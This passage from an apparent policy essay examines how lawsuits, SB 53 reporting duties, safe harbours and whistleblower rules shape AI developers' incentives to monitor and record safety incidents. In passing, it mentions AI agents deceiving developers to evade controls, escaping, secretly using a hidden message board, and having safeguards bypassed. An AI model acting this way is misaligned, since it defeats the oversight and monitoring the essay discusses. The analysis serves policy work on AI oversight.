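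Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common these practices are or what causes them. They also suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the danger of lawsuits, since most incidents never lead to one and the fear of litigation keeps those lawyers in charge. But courts often order firms to hand over investigators' work. In *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, Greenwald (2025) counts nine such orders in twelve cases since 2015. The firms that kept their material private had run two separate investigations, one for the lawyers and one to repair the fault. None of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed did this, mainly because of the cost.

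Lawyers were still giving similar advice in 2025. *Privilege Under Pressure*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests managing who receives updates about a breach and how they receive them. The security blogger Dissent (2025) summarises one of its tips as saving important updates for phone calls, because people can easily forward emails.

Legal risk did much less harm to security testing done before a breach. Courts rarely treat such tests as privileged, yet most participants in the study thought finding flaws early was worth the legal risk. A few lawyers did tone down alarming assessments, and one told a security firm to leave a damning report as a draft.

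### Which AI records could hurt a developer

There seems to be no similar study of AI developers. The uses in this table are inferred from how opponents use comparable records in other industries.

| Record | How it helps the developer | What an opponent could argue from it |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | It can choose safeguards before release | The developer knew what the model could do |
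| Log of monitoring alerts | It can stop an agent and trace the cause | Staff ignored earlier alerts |
| Review of an incident | It can prevent a repeat | An obvious precaution was missing |
| Employee's written warning | Someone with authority can fix the fault | Managers knew and went ahead |
| Outside assessment | It learns of faults its staff missed | The developer rejected expert advice |

If developers behave like the firms in the cybersecurity study, they will continue testing models before release but write less about what went wrong afterwards. A written warning may be the most damaging evidence against a developer in court, because it can show the recklessness that a plaintiff must prove to win punitive damages. A cautious lawyer might therefore ask staff to raise concerns by phone, although concerns that aren't written down are easier to forget.

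The incidents of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. OpenAI published an account of the warnings it had missed, and Anthropic described its own models' behaviour as misaligned, a word many lawyers would have advised against. But both companies chose what to publish, and California alleges that OpenAI withheld information from state investigators.

Monitoring an AI agent also differs from monitoring an employee. Arlen argues that monitoring reduces violations because employees fear being caught. A developer cannot count on an AI agent to respond to that threat, so the developer has to stop the agent or correct the model. Monitoring prevents harm directly if a reviewer halts a run soon after an alert, but an alert that only goes into a log gives the developer evidence against itself without making anyone safer.

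### Reporting duties and safe harbours

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers don't have to report incidents they never discover. For example, they must report when a model deceives them to get around controls and so increases the risk of a catastrophe, but a developer that does not monitor its models would probably never notice this. A fine for failing to report therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor.

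Confidentiality can make reporting less damaging for developers. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests. It did the same for assessments of catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, according to the California State Assembly, but developers now send the state confidential summaries. Confidentiality reduces the bad publicity from an honest report, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the developer responded. The exemption covers requests to the state, so a plaintiff could presumably still demand the developer's own records in a lawsuit.

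A legal safe harbour goes further by protecting a firm from some of the consequences of what it reveals. American aviation has used one since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though accidents and crimes do not qualify. In cybersecurity, Schwarcz and colleagues point to a 2022 federal law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain incidents but provides that reporting does not waive their legal privilege.

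Schwarcz and colleagues would protect the work of responding to a breach from disclosure, whether or not a lawyer directs it, and in exchange require firms to publish a standard set of facts about what happened. Their proposal would suit AI incidents well, because engineers could write freely and victims would still have evidence. A developer could be required to disclose when an agent escaped, which systems it reached and which alerts staff had seen, while its engineers' early guesses about the cause stayed private.

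A safe harbour that removed all liability would leave a firm with no financial reason to consider the harm it still causes. Arlen and Kraakman identified this mistake in state environmental laws that gave firms immunity for violations they found and corrected themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that courts count documentation as evidence of care, which avoids the problem if the developer still pays something for that harm.

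### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

A whistleblower raises the chance that a hidden problem becomes known. In the example with the 60 percent reduction, a firm that put the chance of exposure at 20 percent would hide a violation. If it raised that estimate to 50 percent because an employee might talk, it would do better to report.

SB 53 protects any employee who reports the developer to the authorities with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law, including SB 53 itself. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* shows that the protection is much narrower for dangers that break no law. For those, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must come from certain kinds of incident and exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

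Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although developers often rely on them for safety tests. The state can fine a developer only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. LawAI expects employees' lawsuits over retaliation to deter developers more than this fine, because employees could win damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, so courts may have to decide what an employee can recover.

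In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) traces much of this narrowness to amendments in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, as federal laws for aviation, cars and railways do, and board members. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise as a way to protect trade secrets and limit unfair accusations.

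SB 53 protects safety staff who warn of a catastrophic risk and any employee who reports a violation, so Winshell's claim that it does not protect employees who speak up before harm occurs seems too strong. But the law's conditions could still deter people from reporting early signs of trouble. When OpenAI staff saw an agent using a hidden message board in May 2026, they would have had to decide whether it broke a rule or could lead to a catastrophe. Either way, SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who saw the same thing.

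Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell the board about reports every quarter. This makes a warning harder to suppress, but it also makes it harder for the developer to claim later that its directors didn't know. Some developers may respond by telling fewer employees about incidents, as lawyers did after data breaches. LawAI expects some pressure in the other direction, because a developer that has already reported an incident has a reason to tell its staff, who might otherwise report it themselves.

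### How far each sanction discourages looking

No study seems to have compared the four forms of sanction on this point. The ratings in the table are inferences from the models, the cybersecurity interviews and the AI cases.

| Sanction | When looking raises the expected sanction | When looking lowers it | Likely discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Records prove that the firm knew of a fault | Records prove that it took care | High after an accident, lower before release |
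| Licensing | A fault found after release leads the regulator to withdraw permission | The firm needs test results to get permission | Low before release, possibly high afterwards |
| Fine | Any violation that comes to light brings the same fine | The authority fines firms that don't monitor, or charges less if they report | High or low, depending on the trigger |
| Publicity | The firm must announce what it finds | The firm can fix a fault before outsiders expose it | Moderate |

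Licensing probably does the least to discourage firms from looking for problems, so long as the regulator asks for tests and can check them. In the cybersecurity study, a state insurance regulator could usually make breached insurers share information because it could threaten their licences. Many lawyers, by contrast, saw little benefit in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission.

The risk is greater once a product is on sale. Fable 5 went offline for 18 days after outside researchers found a way past its safeguards. A developer that found a similar weakness itself might hesitate to tell the government, even though Anthropic has promised to give such warnings. Developers would hesitate less if the government let them keep selling a model while they fixed a fault they had reported, unless the danger was immediate.

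Publicity laws could also reward firms for looking for problems. Some breach notification laws require a notice only if the breach is likely to harm someone, so a firm that investigates badly may find no reason to notify anyone. Thaw (2015), in *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, proposes a presumption in favour of notification, so that a firm could stay silent only if it had evidence that people were safe. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, developers with poor logs would have to report more often, which would give them a reason to keep better ones.
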